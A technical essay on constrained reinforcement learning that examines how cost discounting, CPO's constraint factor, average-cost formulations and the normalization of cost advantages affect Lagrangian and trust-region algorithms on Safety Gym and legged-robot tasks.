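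Adding a separate cost critic takes substantial memory and computation when training language models. Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023) applies a Lagrangian version of PPO to a chatbot. Human raters compare answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. One model learns the helpfulness judgments and supplies the reward, and another learns the harmlessness judgments and supplies the cost. Both models score only finished answers, so a reward critic and a cost critic estimate the two scores while the answer is being written. The program combines the critics' advantages using λ, as it would for a robot. Each critic is a language model, with about seven billion parameters in the paper's experiments.

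## Discounting future cost when the limit is undiscounted

Whichever network predicts cost, its target is usually a discounted sum, while a cost limit such as 25 applies to a plain one. For an episode of T steps the two quantities are

$$J_C = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t\Big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad J_C^{\gamma} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma_c^{\,t}\, c_t\Big]$$

CPO, for example, derives its update from the discounted cost sum $J_C^{\gamma}$ (Achiam, 2021, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). In general, this sum equals the undiscounted one only at $\gamma_c = 1$.

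### The same cost at three different times

At $\gamma_c$ = 0.99, the discounted cost of 25 unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode depends heavily on when they happen. A higher discount factor reduces this dependence, as the table shows. The table's first entry is the geometric sum (1 − 0.99²⁵) / (1 − 0.99), and each entry in the last column is the entry for the first 25 steps multiplied by $\gamma_c^{975}$.

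| $\gamma_c$ | First 25 steps | Spread evenly | Last 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 22.2 | 2.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.995 | 23.6 | 5.0 | 0.18 |
| 0.999 | 24.7 | 15.8 | 9.3 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The gap between $J_C$ and $J_C^{\gamma}$ depends on episode length as much as on $\gamma_c$. Discounting multiplies each cost by at least $\gamma_c^{T-1}$, so $J_C$ is at most $1/\gamma_c^{T-1}$ times $J_C^{\gamma}$. At $\gamma_c$ = 0.995, which Achiam used in the original CPO experiments, that factor is 1.07 for a 15-step episode and about 150 for a 1,000-step one. The choice between the two sums hardly mattered in his 15-step task, where a point robot collects apples and avoids bombs, but it could matter a great deal in his 1,000-step task, where a humanoid runs in a circle.

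*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) states a similar condition for a different kind of limit, one on the probability of any violation. It says a discounted cost constraint can safely replace that limit if the discount factor is high enough and the planning horizon is short enough. The paper describes part of its argument as heuristic.

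### What γ_c does in on-policy code

In PPO-Lagrangian, λ responds to the undiscounted episode cost, while the policy learns from advantages computed with $\gamma_c$. The policy still learns from violations late in an episode, despite what the last column of the table might suggest, because on-policy code leaves out the weight $\gamma_c^t$ that the theory applies to step $t$.

The gradient of the discounted cost is

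$$\nabla J_C^{\gamma} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma_c^{\,t}\, \nabla \log \pi(a_t|s_t)\, A_C(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

where the factor $\gamma_c^t$ makes actions late in the episode count for almost nothing. PPO code collects a batch of steps and averages over them with equal weight, so this factor disappears. The only discounting left is inside the advantage, where it depends on the delay between an action and a cost and not on the time since the episode began.

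The difference is easier to see from the side of a single cost. Suppose the advantages use observed costs only, and a collision happens at step k. Each earlier action t receives a share of the blame equal to $\gamma_c^{k-t}$. Adding up the shares gives the total weight that the collision has in the update:

| Collision at step | On-policy code, $\gamma_c$ = 0.99 | True discounted gradient, $\gamma_c$ = 0.99 | Undiscounted |
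|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64 | 37 | 101 |
| 500 | 99 | 3.3 | 501 |
| 975 | 100 | 0.05 | 976 |

In on-policy code, a collision at step 975 therefore weighs as much as one at step 500. With $\gamma_c = 0.99$, the policy update attributes most of the collision's cost to the hundred or so actions just before it. $\gamma_c$ sets this credit-assignment horizon to roughly $1/(1-\gamma_c)$ steps, which is 100 steps at 0.99, 200 at 0.995 and 1,000 at 0.999. Lowering $\lambda_{GAE}$ doesn't change the horizon if the critic is accurate.

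The horizon causes problems when an action has much later consequences that the agent can no longer avoid. Suppose a robot must choose between two routes with equal reward. Route A has one unsafe step right away. Route B has ten unsafe steps that start 300 steps later, and the robot can't leave the route. At $\gamma_c$ = 0.99, A has a predicted cost of 1 and B about 0.47, so the policy learns to take B. If the cost limit is 5, B exceeds it and λ rises. But λ multiplies both predictions, so a larger λ only strengthens the preference for B. The policy starts to prefer A once $\gamma_c$ exceeds about 0.9925.

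This is the strongest case for the argument in *ACPO* (Agnihotri, Jain and Luo, 2023) that discounted costs lead algorithms to policies that are safe in the short term but unsafe in the long term. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) presents the same algorithm and repeats the argument. Neither paper shows how often real tasks have this structure. Safety Gym's navigation tasks mostly seem to lack it, because hazards are local, the layout changes every episode, and a robot can usually steer around a hazard it meets 300 steps later.

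### Converting the limit for a discounted critic

Some off-policy programs update λ from the cost critic's prediction, so the prediction must be in the same units as the limit. With $\gamma_c$ = 0.99 and an unconverted limit of 25, a policy with evenly spread costs could take 250 unsafe steps in 1,000, ten times what the limit allows, before its discounted cost reached 25.

The usual remedy is to convert the limit. A policy that exactly meets the limit d over T steps has an average cost of d/T per step. If the cost is the same at every step, its discounted sum is

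$$d_\gamma = \frac{d}{T} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma_c^{\,t} = \frac{d}{T}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma_c^{\,T}}{1-\gamma_c}$$

which turns 25 into 2.5 for 1,000 steps at $\gamma_c$ = 0.99. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) derives this formula and states the assumption behind it, that unsafe steps occur uniformly. For long episodes, it drops the term $\gamma_c^T$ and simply divides the allowed frequency of unsafe steps by 1 − $\gamma_c$. Its own tasks allow 10% of steps to be unsafe, which gives a limit of 0.1 / 0.01 = 10.

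*CAL* (zifanwu, 2024), the code for the paper by Wu and colleagues on underestimated cost, uses the same formula. Its Safety Gym tasks have 400 steps and a limit of 10, the same 2.5% of steps as the usual 25 in 1,000. At $\gamma_c$ = 0.99, the program calculates a discounted limit of 10 × (1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰) / 0.01 / 400, or about 2.46. It raises λ when the critics' average prediction is above this limit and lowers λ when it is below. If $\gamma_c$ is 1, the program uses the original limit.

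The conversion is unreliable when costs are uneven over an episode and the program compares the limit with the cost predicted from the first state. A policy with three unsafe steps at the start of a 1,000-step episode has a discounted cost of 2.97, so it fails the converted limit of 2.5 even though its total cost of 3 is far below the original limit of 25. A policy that behaves safely for 367 steps and unsafely for the remaining 633 has a discounted cost just under 2.5, so it passes despite a total cost of 633.

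CAL's code largely avoids this problem because it averages the prediction over states from the whole replay buffer. A late violation raises the predicted cost of the states just before it, and those states are in the average too. Suppose the critic is exact, costs stop at the end of the episode, and the buffer holds only the current policy's steps. The average prediction is then about 2.5 for 25 costs at the end of a 1,000-step episode, 2.25 for evenly spread costs and 0.3 for 25 costs at the start. The policy with 633 unsafe steps gets an average of 63 and fails by a wide margin. The average still undercounts early costs, so a policy could take 79 unsafe steps at the start of each episode and pass.

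Two details of the code complicate the comparison in practice. The buffer holds up to a million steps, so many of its states and actions come from older policies. Also, on Safety Gym tasks the cost critics always add a predicted future cost, even at the end of an episode, so they estimate the cost of a task that never ends. If costs are evenly spread, their prediction is then 2.5 in every state, close to the converted limit of 2.46.

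On the other set of tasks, simulated walking and running robots, CAL uses its limits without conversion. The cost is the robot's speed, and the limit for the half-cheetah robot is 151.989. The evaluation code also discounts the cost, so the limit and the measured cost are on the same scale. A steady speed of about 1.52 per step gives a discounted cost of 152 and an undiscounted cost of 1,520. The program prints the test cost under the same label for both sets of tasks, but it is discounted for the robots and undiscounted for Safety Gym.

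### The 1/(1 − γ) factor in CPO's constraint

CPO doesn't use a slowly changing multiplier. At each update it solves a small optimization problem that predicts the next policy's cost and keeps the prediction under the limit:

$$J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{\bar A_C(\pi)}{1-\gamma} \le d$$

The first term is the cost of the current policy, $\pi_k$. The second estimates how much the cost will change under the new policy, π. Here $\bar A_C(\pi)$ is the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions in the states that the current policy visited. The average discounts states that come later in the episode, and its weights include a factor of 1 − γ so that they add up to 1. It is therefore a change per step, and multiplying by 1/(1 − γ) converts this to a total. At γ = 0.99, an average cost advantage of 0.01 gives a predicted rise of 1 in discounted cost.

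The formula is consistent if $J_C$ and d are discounted too. Benchmarks set d = 25 for an undiscounted sum, so the factor no longer fits. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *e-COP*, derived the equivalent formula for episodes of a fixed length H, without discounting:

$$J_C(\pi) - J_C(\pi') = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}\big[A^{\pi'}_{C,h}(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

Over an episode of H steps, the undiscounted sum of cost advantages equals H times their average, so the factor for a 1,000-step episode is 1,000, compared with 100 for a discount factor of 0.99. Code that combines an undiscounted cost with the discounted factor therefore predicts only about a tenth of the real change in cost. If the current policy's cost is 24 and the limit is 25, this code would allow an average cost advantage of 0.01 per step, which could add about 10 to the episode cost instead of 1.

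Other code omits the factor. OmniSafe's *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* documents PCPO, a variant of CPO that first improves reward and then moves the policy back towards the constraint. The page gives the constraint as $J^C(\pi_k) + \mathbb{E}[A^C] \le d$, and its code passes `ep_costs` to the line search as the violation. Taken literally, this allows a policy with a cost of 24 and a limit of 25 an average cost advantage of up to 1 per step. Since a step can cost at most 1, the constraint would have almost no effect until the policy broke the limit. At a cost of 30, the formula requires an average cost advantage of −5, which no policy can reach with costs between 0 and 1.

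CPO would then optimize reward and mostly ignore cost while under the limit. Over the limit, its optimization problem would have no solution, and it would fall back on a recovery step that only reduces cost. PCPO would instead compute a correction that is far too long and rely on its line search to shorten it. A simple fix is to divide the excess cost by the episode length, so that both terms are changes per step.

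The factor matters less in Lagrangian methods, because λ can adjust to compensate for it. Belouadah and colleagues keep 1/(1 − γ) in their cost term, which at γ = 0.99 multiplies the effect of any given λ on the policy by 100. Their method also adds a correction whose length is the excess cost divided by the size of the constraint's gradient. This correction does depend on the factor, since a gradient ten times too small would make it ten times too long, though they clip and smooth the scaling. The paper defines cost as a discounted sum, but its results compare average episode costs with a limit of 25.

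CPO exceeded the cost limit in nearly every Safety Gym environment, although its predicted cost appeared to stay within it. Combining discounted advantages with an undiscounted limit may help explain this. Critic errors and the use of the old policy's states are other possible causes, and Achiam did not measure them separately.

### Discounting less, or not at all

Raising $\gamma_c$ towards 1 narrows the gap but makes the cost estimate noisier, because more future steps enter the sum. Suppose each step is unsafe with probability 0.025, independently of the others. The standard deviation is then about 1.1 for the discounted future cost at $\gamma_c$ = 0.99 and about 4.9 for the undiscounted cost of a 1,000-step episode. An action that prevents a single collision changes both sums by roughly 1, so detecting its effect takes about 20 times as much data at $\gamma_c$ = 1 as at 0.99. Real violations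 come in clusters, which makes both standard deviations larger.

CPO's guarantee also weakens quickly. Achiam proved that one update exceeds the limit by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where δ is the permitted change in the policy and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With his setting of δ = 0.01, the bound is about 1,400 $\epsilon_C$ at γ = 0.99, 5,600 $\epsilon_C$ at 0.995 and 141,000 $\epsilon_C$ at 0.999. Even the first is too loose to say much about a limit of 25, and at γ = 1 the bound is infinite.

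With a cost discount factor of exactly 1, the critic also needs the remaining time as an input. If each step of a 1000-step episode costs 0.025, a state at step 10 has about 25 units of future cost and an identical state at step 990 has 0.25. A critic that can't observe the time predicts about 12.5 for both, and is wrong by up to 12.5 in either direction. Safety Gym has a sensor for the remaining time, but it is off by default, according to the Safety Gym documentation included in zifanwu's code.

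Time limits cause a further problem in code that, like OmniSafe's, adds the critic's prediction for the final state when time runs out. If $\gamma_c$ = 1 and the policy keeps incurring costs, no finite predictions can satisfy this rule, because each state's value must equal the next state's value plus a positive average cost. The critic's predictions would keep growing during training. To prevent this, the program has to treat the time limit as a real end, with no cost after it, and include the remaining time in the state.

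### Policies that depend on the time step

e-COP takes the finite episode as its starting point. Both return and cost are undiscounted sums over H steps, so the limit needs no conversion and the constraint has no 1/(1 − γ) factor.

The drawback is that the best policy now depends on the time step. Suppose a robot can reach a goal in 30 steps by a safe detour or in 10 steps through a hazard. With 500 steps left, the detour is usually better. With 15 steps left, only the hazardous route earns the reward, and it may be worth the cost. In an endless discounted task, a single policy that ignores time can be optimal. For a fixed-length episode, e-COP uses a separate policy for each time step and works backwards from the last one, solving one optimization problem per step. Applied literally to a 1,000-step Safety Gym episode, that would mean 1,000 sets of policy weights and 1,000 problems per update.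 A single network that takes the remaining time as an input is an approximation that needs less computation and memory, but it requires a clock again.

To make the method practical, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues also clip the advantages as PPO does and add a quadratic penalty that starts shortly before the policy reaches the limit. They report that e-COP did best or nearly best on a range of Safety Gym tasks against adapted versions of PPO, CPO, PCPO and two other algorithms. The quadratic penalty could account for part of this lead, since it damps swings across the limit, a common problem with Lagrangian methods. So we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement comes from removing the discount.

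### Limiting the average cost per step

Another approach removes the episode from the problem. The average-cost formulation limits the long-run cost per step:

$$\bar{J}_C(\pi) = \lim_{N \to \infty} \frac{1}{N}\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} c_t\Big] \le \frac{d}{T}$$

A limit of 25 per 1,000 steps becomes 0.025 per step, and early and late costs count equally. An undiscounted sum of future costs would be infinite here, so the critic predicts how much more cost than average will follow a state:

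$$\bar{V}_C(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \big(c_t - \bar{J}_C(\pi)\big) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big]$$

If the average cost is 0.025 and a robot near a hazard is likely to incur 3 extra unsafe steps before its behaviour returns to normal, the value of that state is about 3. No discount is needed because the extra cost fades once the robot's behaviour is back to normal.

*On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) gives a version of CPO for this setting that estimates the new value function with a separate cost critic and has no 1/(1 − γ) factor in its linearized constraint. Agnihotri, Jain and Luo's ACPO algorithm builds on this approach. They show that CPO's original bound becomes useless as γ approaches 1, and derive a new one that depends on how much the policy's long-run distribution of states changes when its actions change.

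The formulation assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so that long-run averages don't depend on the starting state. A robot that breaks permanently in a collision violates this assumption. The formulation is a poor fit for tasks where the first few steps matter most, since a long-run average gives them no weight. The critic is also harder to train. Adding the same constant to its prediction for every state leaves the one-step errors unchanged, so training on those errors doesn't stop the predictions from drifting.

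Agnihotri and colleagues compared ACPO with CPO, PCPO and PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, all at γ = 0.999, on tasks such as collecting objects while avoiding bombs. Each result is the mean of five runs. ACPO's average reward was 52.5% higher than CPO's with the point robot and 41.1% higher with a four-legged one, with no more constraint violation. They argue that a discount factor close to 1 isn't enough to make CPO work well for average costs.

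The experiments don't isolate the effect of discounting, however. ACPO also estimates advantages differently, uses a different line search, and includes reward in the recovery step that CPO uses to get back under the limit. The results for one baseline, ATRPO, suggest that these changes matter. ATRPO is an average-reward algorithm that also has no discount factor, and Agnihotri and colleagues gave it a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint. On several tasks it was among the worst algorithms, earning little reward and exceeding the cost limit. Removing the discount was therefore not enough to produce ACPO's results. The study also didn't run CPO at a lower γ, so it can't show whether raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 helped or hurt.

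### What experiments say about γ_c

No published experiment seems to vary $\gamma_c$ alone in a constrained algorithm and report the resulting cost and return. *SaFormer* (2023) instead tests its method, which learns from a fixed dataset, under both discounted and undiscounted cost limits. All the baselines broke the undiscounted limits, while SaFormer still performed well. This suggests that success under a discounted limit doesn't carry over to an undiscounted one. But the two settings also differ in how strict their limits are, and the comparison changes the constraint rather than the discount factor used in training.

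Achiam's search over $\lambda_{GAE}$ for cost is closer to a test of the horizon, since lowering that parameter also reduces how far ahead observed costs count. He kept γ at 0.995 and tried 0.5, 0.92 and 1. The point robot did equally well with all three. The ant and humanoid robots needed a value below 1, because at 1 the program greatly overestimated the size of the cost gradient and took unsafe steps. He chose 0.5, and 0.92 worked nearly as well. The thesis gives no costs or returns for the individual settings. With 0.5, the weight on later prediction errors halves at every step, so the ant and humanoid learned to meet their limits while relying on the critic for anything more than a few steps ahead.

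In theory, $\gamma_c$ should directly change the reported cost when code compares a discounted prediction from the first state with an undiscounted limit. If costs are spread evenly over 1,000 steps and the policy uses all of a limit of 25, the undiscounted cost should be about 250 at $\gamma_c$ = 0.99, 126 at 0.995 and 40 at 0.999. Converting the limit to its discounted equivalent should remove most of this dependence.

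PPO-Lagrangian should end up near the limit at any reasonable $\gamma_c$, because λ responds to the measured episode cost, except on tasks like the one with two routes, where a larger λ makes the choice worse. On other tasks, $\gamma_c$ should mainly affect the return. A longer horizon lets the policy give up less reward for each unit of cost it avoids if its actions have distant consequences. If they don't, the longer horizon mostly adds noise, which should slow learning and make the episode cost swing more widely around the limit. Safety Gym's hazards are local, so actions there mostly lack distant consequences, and raising $\gamma_c$ might well lower return. Nobody appears to have tested that either.

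## Rescaling the cost advantage before the policy update

The critic and the discount factor determine how large the cost advantages are, and λ then multiplies them. Reward and cost rarely come in comparable units, so the two sets of advantages can easily differ in size by a factor of ten. Many programs therefore rescale one or both signals before combining them. The usual method is standardization, which subtracts the batch mean μ and divides by the batch standard deviation σ:

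$$\tilde A = \frac{\hat A - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

The constant ε, which is $10^{-8}$ in OmniSafe's code, only prevents division by zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that very large advantages make policy updates too aggressive and tiny ones make them vanish, so standardization often helps ordinary PPO. Dividing by σ mostly changes the step length when there is one signal, but with two signals it also changes their relative weight.

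### Five ways to combine reward and cost

The table lists five treatments of the advantages. The third column gives the weight of one unit of cost advantage relative to one unit of reward advantage. The last column shows that weight for λ = 0.5, $\sigma_R$ = 0.5 and $\sigma_C$ = 0.05.

| Treatment | Combined advantage | Weight on cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | $A_R - \lambda A_C$ | $\lambda$ | 0.5 |
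| Both centred | $(A_R - \mu_R) - \lambda (A_C - \mu_C)$ | $\lambda$ | 0.5 |
| Reward standardized, cost centred | $\frac{A_R - \mu_R}{\sigma_R} - \lambda (A_C - \mu_C)$ | $\lambda \sigma_R$ | 0.25 |
| Both standardized | $\frac{A_R - \mu_R}{\sigma_R} - \lambda \frac{A_C - \mu_C}{\sigma_C}$ | $\lambda \sigma_R / \sigma_C$ | 5 |
| Mixed, then standardized | $\frac{M - \mu_M}{\sigma_M}$ with $M = A_R - \lambda A_C$ | $\lambda$ | 0.5 |

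*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses the raw cost advantage. OmniSafe's buffer code can standardize the reward advantage and centre the cost advantage, because its `standardized_adv_c` setting, despite the name, only subtracts the mean.

To see where the weights come from, take the version with both signals standardized and pull out the factor $1/\sigma_R$:

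$$\frac{A_R - \mu_R}{\sigma_R} - \lambda\,\frac{A_C - \mu_C}{\sigma_C} = \frac{1}{\sigma_R}\Big[A_R - \lambda\,\frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_C}\,A_C\Big] + \text{constant}$$

The constant doesn't change the expected gradient, because raising the probability of some actions lowers that of others by the same total. The factor $1/\sigma_R$ scales the whole update. What remains is an ordinary Lagrangian update with the multiplier

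$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda\,\frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_C}$$

With $\sigma_R$ = 0.5 and $\sigma_C$ = 0.05, standardization makes the effective weight on cost ten times the λ in the training log. If the cost advantages vary more than the reward advantages, it weakens the penalty.

The robot near a collision had a reward advantage of 0.6 and a cost advantage of 0.75 for its first action. With raw advantages, PPO starts to discourage the action once λ exceeds 0.8. If the code standardizes both advantages, and their means are zero, the combined advantage is 1.2 − 15λ and the threshold falls to 0.08. If it standardizes only the reward advantage, the combined advantage is 1.2 − 0.75λ and the threshold rises to 1.6.

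PPO-Lagrangian can compensate for the rescaling, because λ keeps rising until the measured cost meets the limit. If the σs stayed constant, all these versions would settle at the same balance between reward and cost, but with different values of λ and after different amounts of time. At SafePO's initial rate of about 0.035 per epoch, λ passes 0.08 after 3 epochs, 0.8 after 23 and 1.6 after 46.

If the policy exceeds the limit by 35 per episode until λ reaches the threshold, and each epoch has 20 episodes, the 43 extra epochs that the slowest version takes compared with the fastest would add roughly 30,000 unsafe steps. Over a run of 10 million steps, this would raise the reported cost rate by about 0.003, compared with a limit of 0.025. The final episode cost would be the same.

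### What dividing by 1 + λ does

SafePO divides the combined advantage by 1 + λ, which scales the reward and cost terms by the same factor without changing their balance. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) uses the same division. With $u = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$, the reward has weight 1 − u and the cost has weight u.

Dividing by $1+\lambda$ works best when the reward and cost advantages are about the same size. If they are standardized and uncorrelated, the combined advantage has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}/(1+\lambda)$, which stays between 0.71 and 1 for any λ ≥ 0. With raw advantages and the σs from the example, the combined standard deviation falls from 0.5 at λ = 0 to 0.064 at λ = 10, even though reward and cost contribute equally at that point.

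Adam makes up for much of this shrinkage, but it doesn't preserve the balance between the policy term and the other terms in the loss. Many PPO programs add a small bonus for keeping the policy random, and that bonus gains influence when the advantages shrink. If the code standardizes the combined advantage after dividing by 1 + λ, the division has no effect.

### Rare violations and amplified noise

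The effective weight also changes during training, because $\sigma_C$ depends on how often the policy gets into danger. Suppose 1% of steps have a cost advantage of +0.5 or −0.5, and the rest contain only critic errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. Then $\sigma_C$ is about 0.05. After standardization, the dangerous steps have cost advantages of about +10 or −10, and the errors have a standard deviation of about 0.2.

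If the next batch has no dangerous steps, $\sigma_C$ drops to 0.01, and standardization enlarges the critic's errors to a typical size of 1. At λ = 0.5, the cost term is then half as large as the reward term and consists entirely of errors. Without standardization, the cost term would be 1% of that size. Errors that differ randomly from step to step largely average out, but a critic tends to make similar errors in similar states, and these push the policy in a consistent direction.

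The λ update corrects for this only slowly. When $\sigma_C$ falls from 0.05 to 0.01, the effective weight on cost rises fivefold at once. λ would have to fall from 0.5 to 0.1 to undo that, which takes about 11 epochs at 0.035 per epoch. When violations return, $\sigma_C$ grows and the weight on each unit of cost drops just as the policy becomes unsafe. Standardization keeps the total size of the cost signal constant, so only a rise in λ can make the policy respond more strongly when violations become more common.

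Standardizing small minibatches separately makes the effective λ vary even within an epoch. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that minibatch statistics are noisy. If 1% of steps are dangerous and the batch size is 64, a value that appears in SafePO's documentation, about 53% of minibatches contain no dangerous step. In these, $\sigma_C$ is about 0.01, while a single dangerous step raises it to about 0.06. The effective λ would therefore change by a factor of six from one gradient step to the next. Computing the statistics once over the whole epoch avoids this.

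The clearest experiments on this kind of amplification come from language models. *Part I* (2025) compared full advantage normalization with subtracting only the mean in reinforcement learning for reasoning tasks. When nearly all rewards in a batch were the same, dividing by the very small standard deviation inflated the advantages, and the version without the division was more stable. When rewards varied more, both versions worked about equally well. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) found that removing normalization entirely kept the advantages in a small, stable range and improved validation performance. It also points out that subtracting the mean can turn a small positive advantage negative.

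These experiments had no cost signal, but cost advantages under a nearly safe policy are similar because almost all of them are close to zero. A simple protection is to set a minimum value for $\sigma_C$. A minimum of 0.05 would leave the example's critic errors at 0.2 in the batch without dangerous steps. However, the programmer then has to choose this minimum, which again depends on the units of cost.

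Another option is to reduce the critic's errors. Lee, Schroth and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion* that an ordinary cost critic often predicted negative costs when the policy was almost perfectly safe. Restricting the critic's output layer to positive numbers lowered violations from 0.28 to 0.05 per episode in a task with torque limits and barely changed reward.

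### Why CPO needs real cost units

CPO's constraint formula compares the predicted change in cost with the remaining budget, so the cost advantages must be in the same units as $J_C$ and d, apart from the factor 1/(1 − γ). CPO has no slowly adapting multiplier that could compensate for a change of scale.

Suppose γ = 0.99, the limit is 25, $\sigma_C$ is 0.05, and all costs are discounted. If the policy's cost is 24, the constraint allows an average cost advantage of up to 0.01. If the program uses standardized advantages in the same formula, the limit of 0.01 applies to their average, which is only 0.0005 before standardization. The policy can then use only a twentieth of its remaining budget in one update.

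If the policy's cost is 30, the average cost advantage should be −0.05. With standardization, the real average only has to reach −0.0025, a twentieth of the necessary reduction. Dividing by a small $\sigma_C$ therefore makes CPO too strict while the policy is safe and too lenient once it exceeds the limit.

Subtracting the mean is nearly harmless. By definition, the current policy's advantages average zero in every state, so a nonzero batch mean comes from critic errors or sampling noise. A mean of 0.01 would make the constraint predict a cost increase of 1 even if the policy didn't change. Subtracting the mean removes this false increase and leaves the constraint's gradient unchanged on average.

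A program can still standardize if it converts the rest of the constraint too. Lee and colleagues multiply the constraint by 1 − γ, subtract and add the mean, and divide everything by $\sigma_C$:

$$\frac{(1-\gamma)\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d) + \mu_C}{\sigma_C} + \mathbb{E}[\tilde A_C] \le 0$$

In the example with a cost of 30 and $\mu_C$ = 0, the fraction equals 0.05 / 0.05 = 1, so the standardized advantages must average −1 or less. That is −0.05 in the original units, so the constraint hasn't changed.

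### An ablation with a walking robot

Lee and colleagues also ran what appears to be the only published ablation that isolates cost-advantage normalization. They trained a simulated four-legged robot, ANYmal C, to walk on flat ground without any joint moving faster than 6 radians per second, and set the cost limit to zero. They used P3O, which subtracts a penalty for predicted violations, weighted by a fixed κ, from PPO's objective. P3O standardizes the reward advantages but uses raw cost advantages, while N-P3O standardizes both and converts the constraint as shown above.

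| Algorithm | κ | Episode reward | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without constraint | – | 24.96 | 533.44 |
| P3O | 1 | 25.23 | 61.84 |
| P3O | 10 | 25.19 | 5.16 |
| P3O | 30 | 24.88 | 2.95 |
| P3O | 60 | 24.71 | 1.28 |
| P3O | 120 | 24.13 | 0.96 |
| N-P3O | 1 | 24.13 | 0.49 |

At κ = 1, normalization cut violations from about 62 to 0.5 per episode and lowered reward by about 4%. Raising κ to 120 without normalization did nearly as well, with the same reward and 0.96 violations. The difference in violations is smaller than the spread in either result (±1.35 and ±0.88). Most of the improvement therefore came from a heavier weight on cost, as the effective-λ formula predicts. If κ = 1 with normalization is equivalent to κ ≈ 120 without it, $\sigma_C$ was around 0.008.

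In practice, normalization made tuning easier, since N-P3O worked on the first try and P3O took five. The benefit is probably smaller for PPO-Lagrangian, where λ would rise by itself to make up for small cost advantages. Lee and colleagues tested PPO-Lagrangian only with normalized advantages, so there seems to be no published comparison of an adaptive λ with and without cost normalization.

Their PPO-Lagrangian runs do show how strong a modest λ becomes after standardization. The code keeps λ positive by computing it as $\ln(1 + e^x)$, so starting values of 0 and −1.5 for $x$ give weights of about 0.69 and 0.20. The run that started at 0.69 earned a reward of only 1.69, with almost no violations. With the weight fixed at 0.20, the robot earned 25.05, with 4.42 violations per episode. Because the limit was zero, λ could never fall, and standardization kept the cost signal large no matter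 how safe the robot became. In *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026), a related shift applied to normalized advantages had a similar effect. A shift of 1.0, about one standard deviation, made the policy collapse, while 0.5 worked.

To keep the policy from settling too early, Lee and colleagues raise κ from 0.1 to 0.2 during training. Both values are well below the 1 that worked on flat ground, which weakens their argument that κ keeps the same meaning in every task once the advantages are normalized.

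Normalization also can't remove differences in the shape of the cost. With N-P3O at κ = 1, a cost of 1 whenever any joint was too fast led to 0.53 violations per episode, and a cost equal to the number of such joints led to 0.54. When the cost was the square of the excess speed, violations rose to 2.77, because small excesses then produced almost no cost.

### Making λ independent of the reward's scale

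Stooke and colleagues rescale the policy gradients instead of the advantages. Their main contribution is a new rule for λ, borrowed from industrial controllers, that responds to the current excess cost and its rate of change as well as to the accumulated excess. The controller has several settings to tune, and the right value for each depends on the reward's scale. If every reward is ten times larger, the best policy is the same, but λ must be ten times larger to produce it.

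They therefore multiply the cost gradient by the ratio of the two gradients' lengths:

$$\nabla L = (1-u)\,\nabla J_R - u\,\beta\,\nabla J_C, \qquad \beta = \frac{\lVert \nabla J_R \rVert}{\lVert \nabla J_C \rVert}$$

At λ = 1 (u = 0.5), reward and cost then contribute equally to the update, whatever their units. The ratio plays the same role as $\sigma_R/\sigma_C$, but it compares how strongly each signal affects the policy's weights. Two signals with the same standard deviation can still produce gradients of different sizes, because one may be mostly noise that cancels out in the gradient.

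The method was tested on a Safety Gym goal task with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. Without β, the learning curves differed greatly, and multiplying rewards by 10 had the same effect as dividing all controller settings by 10. With β, the curves for cost, return and λ were nearly identical at all three scales. Tests with a four-legged robot gave similar results. A version that measured how far each signal would move the policy's action probabilities also worked, though less uniformly.

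These tests show that β saves the programmer from retuning λ when the reward's scale changes, but not that it produces safer policies than a well-tuned λ. β also has the same weakness as standardization when violations are rare, because a tiny cost gradient makes it very large. Stooke and colleagues average β over recent updates, which reduces the effect of one batch without violations but not of a long series of such batches. They turned β off in their other experiments and simply multiplied costs by 1/10.

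### Several constraints

Scale is harder to manage with many constraints, since each has its own units. Kim and colleagues trained walking robots with 11 constraints, including a limit of 0.025 on the average fraction of joints outside their allowed positions and a limit of 0.35 on unwanted body movement. They standardized the reward advantages and each constraint's cost advantages separately.

For every constraint, the algorithm adds to the objective the logarithm of the remaining budget, divided by a number t. This term falls steeply as a policy approaches a limit and is undefined beyond it. While a constraint is violated, the program therefore raises that constraint's limit to the current cost plus a small fraction α of the true limit. Because the cost advantages have zero mean, the predicted change in cost for an unchanged policy is exactly zero, so that policy always fits within the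 raised limit.

Even after standardization, violations of stricter limits have more influence on the policy update. In their formula, the weight on a violated constraint is 1/(tαD), where D is its limit per step. With t = 100 and α = 0.02, the weight is 20 for a limit of 0.025 and about 1.4 for a limit of 0.35.

The method kept robots weighing between 11 and 135 kg within their limits, with only one reward coefficient adjusted from robot to robot. Lee and colleagues cite this work as evidence that normalization helps across tasks, but Kim and colleagues' ablations varied t and α and always kept the normalization, so the results support the method as a whole.

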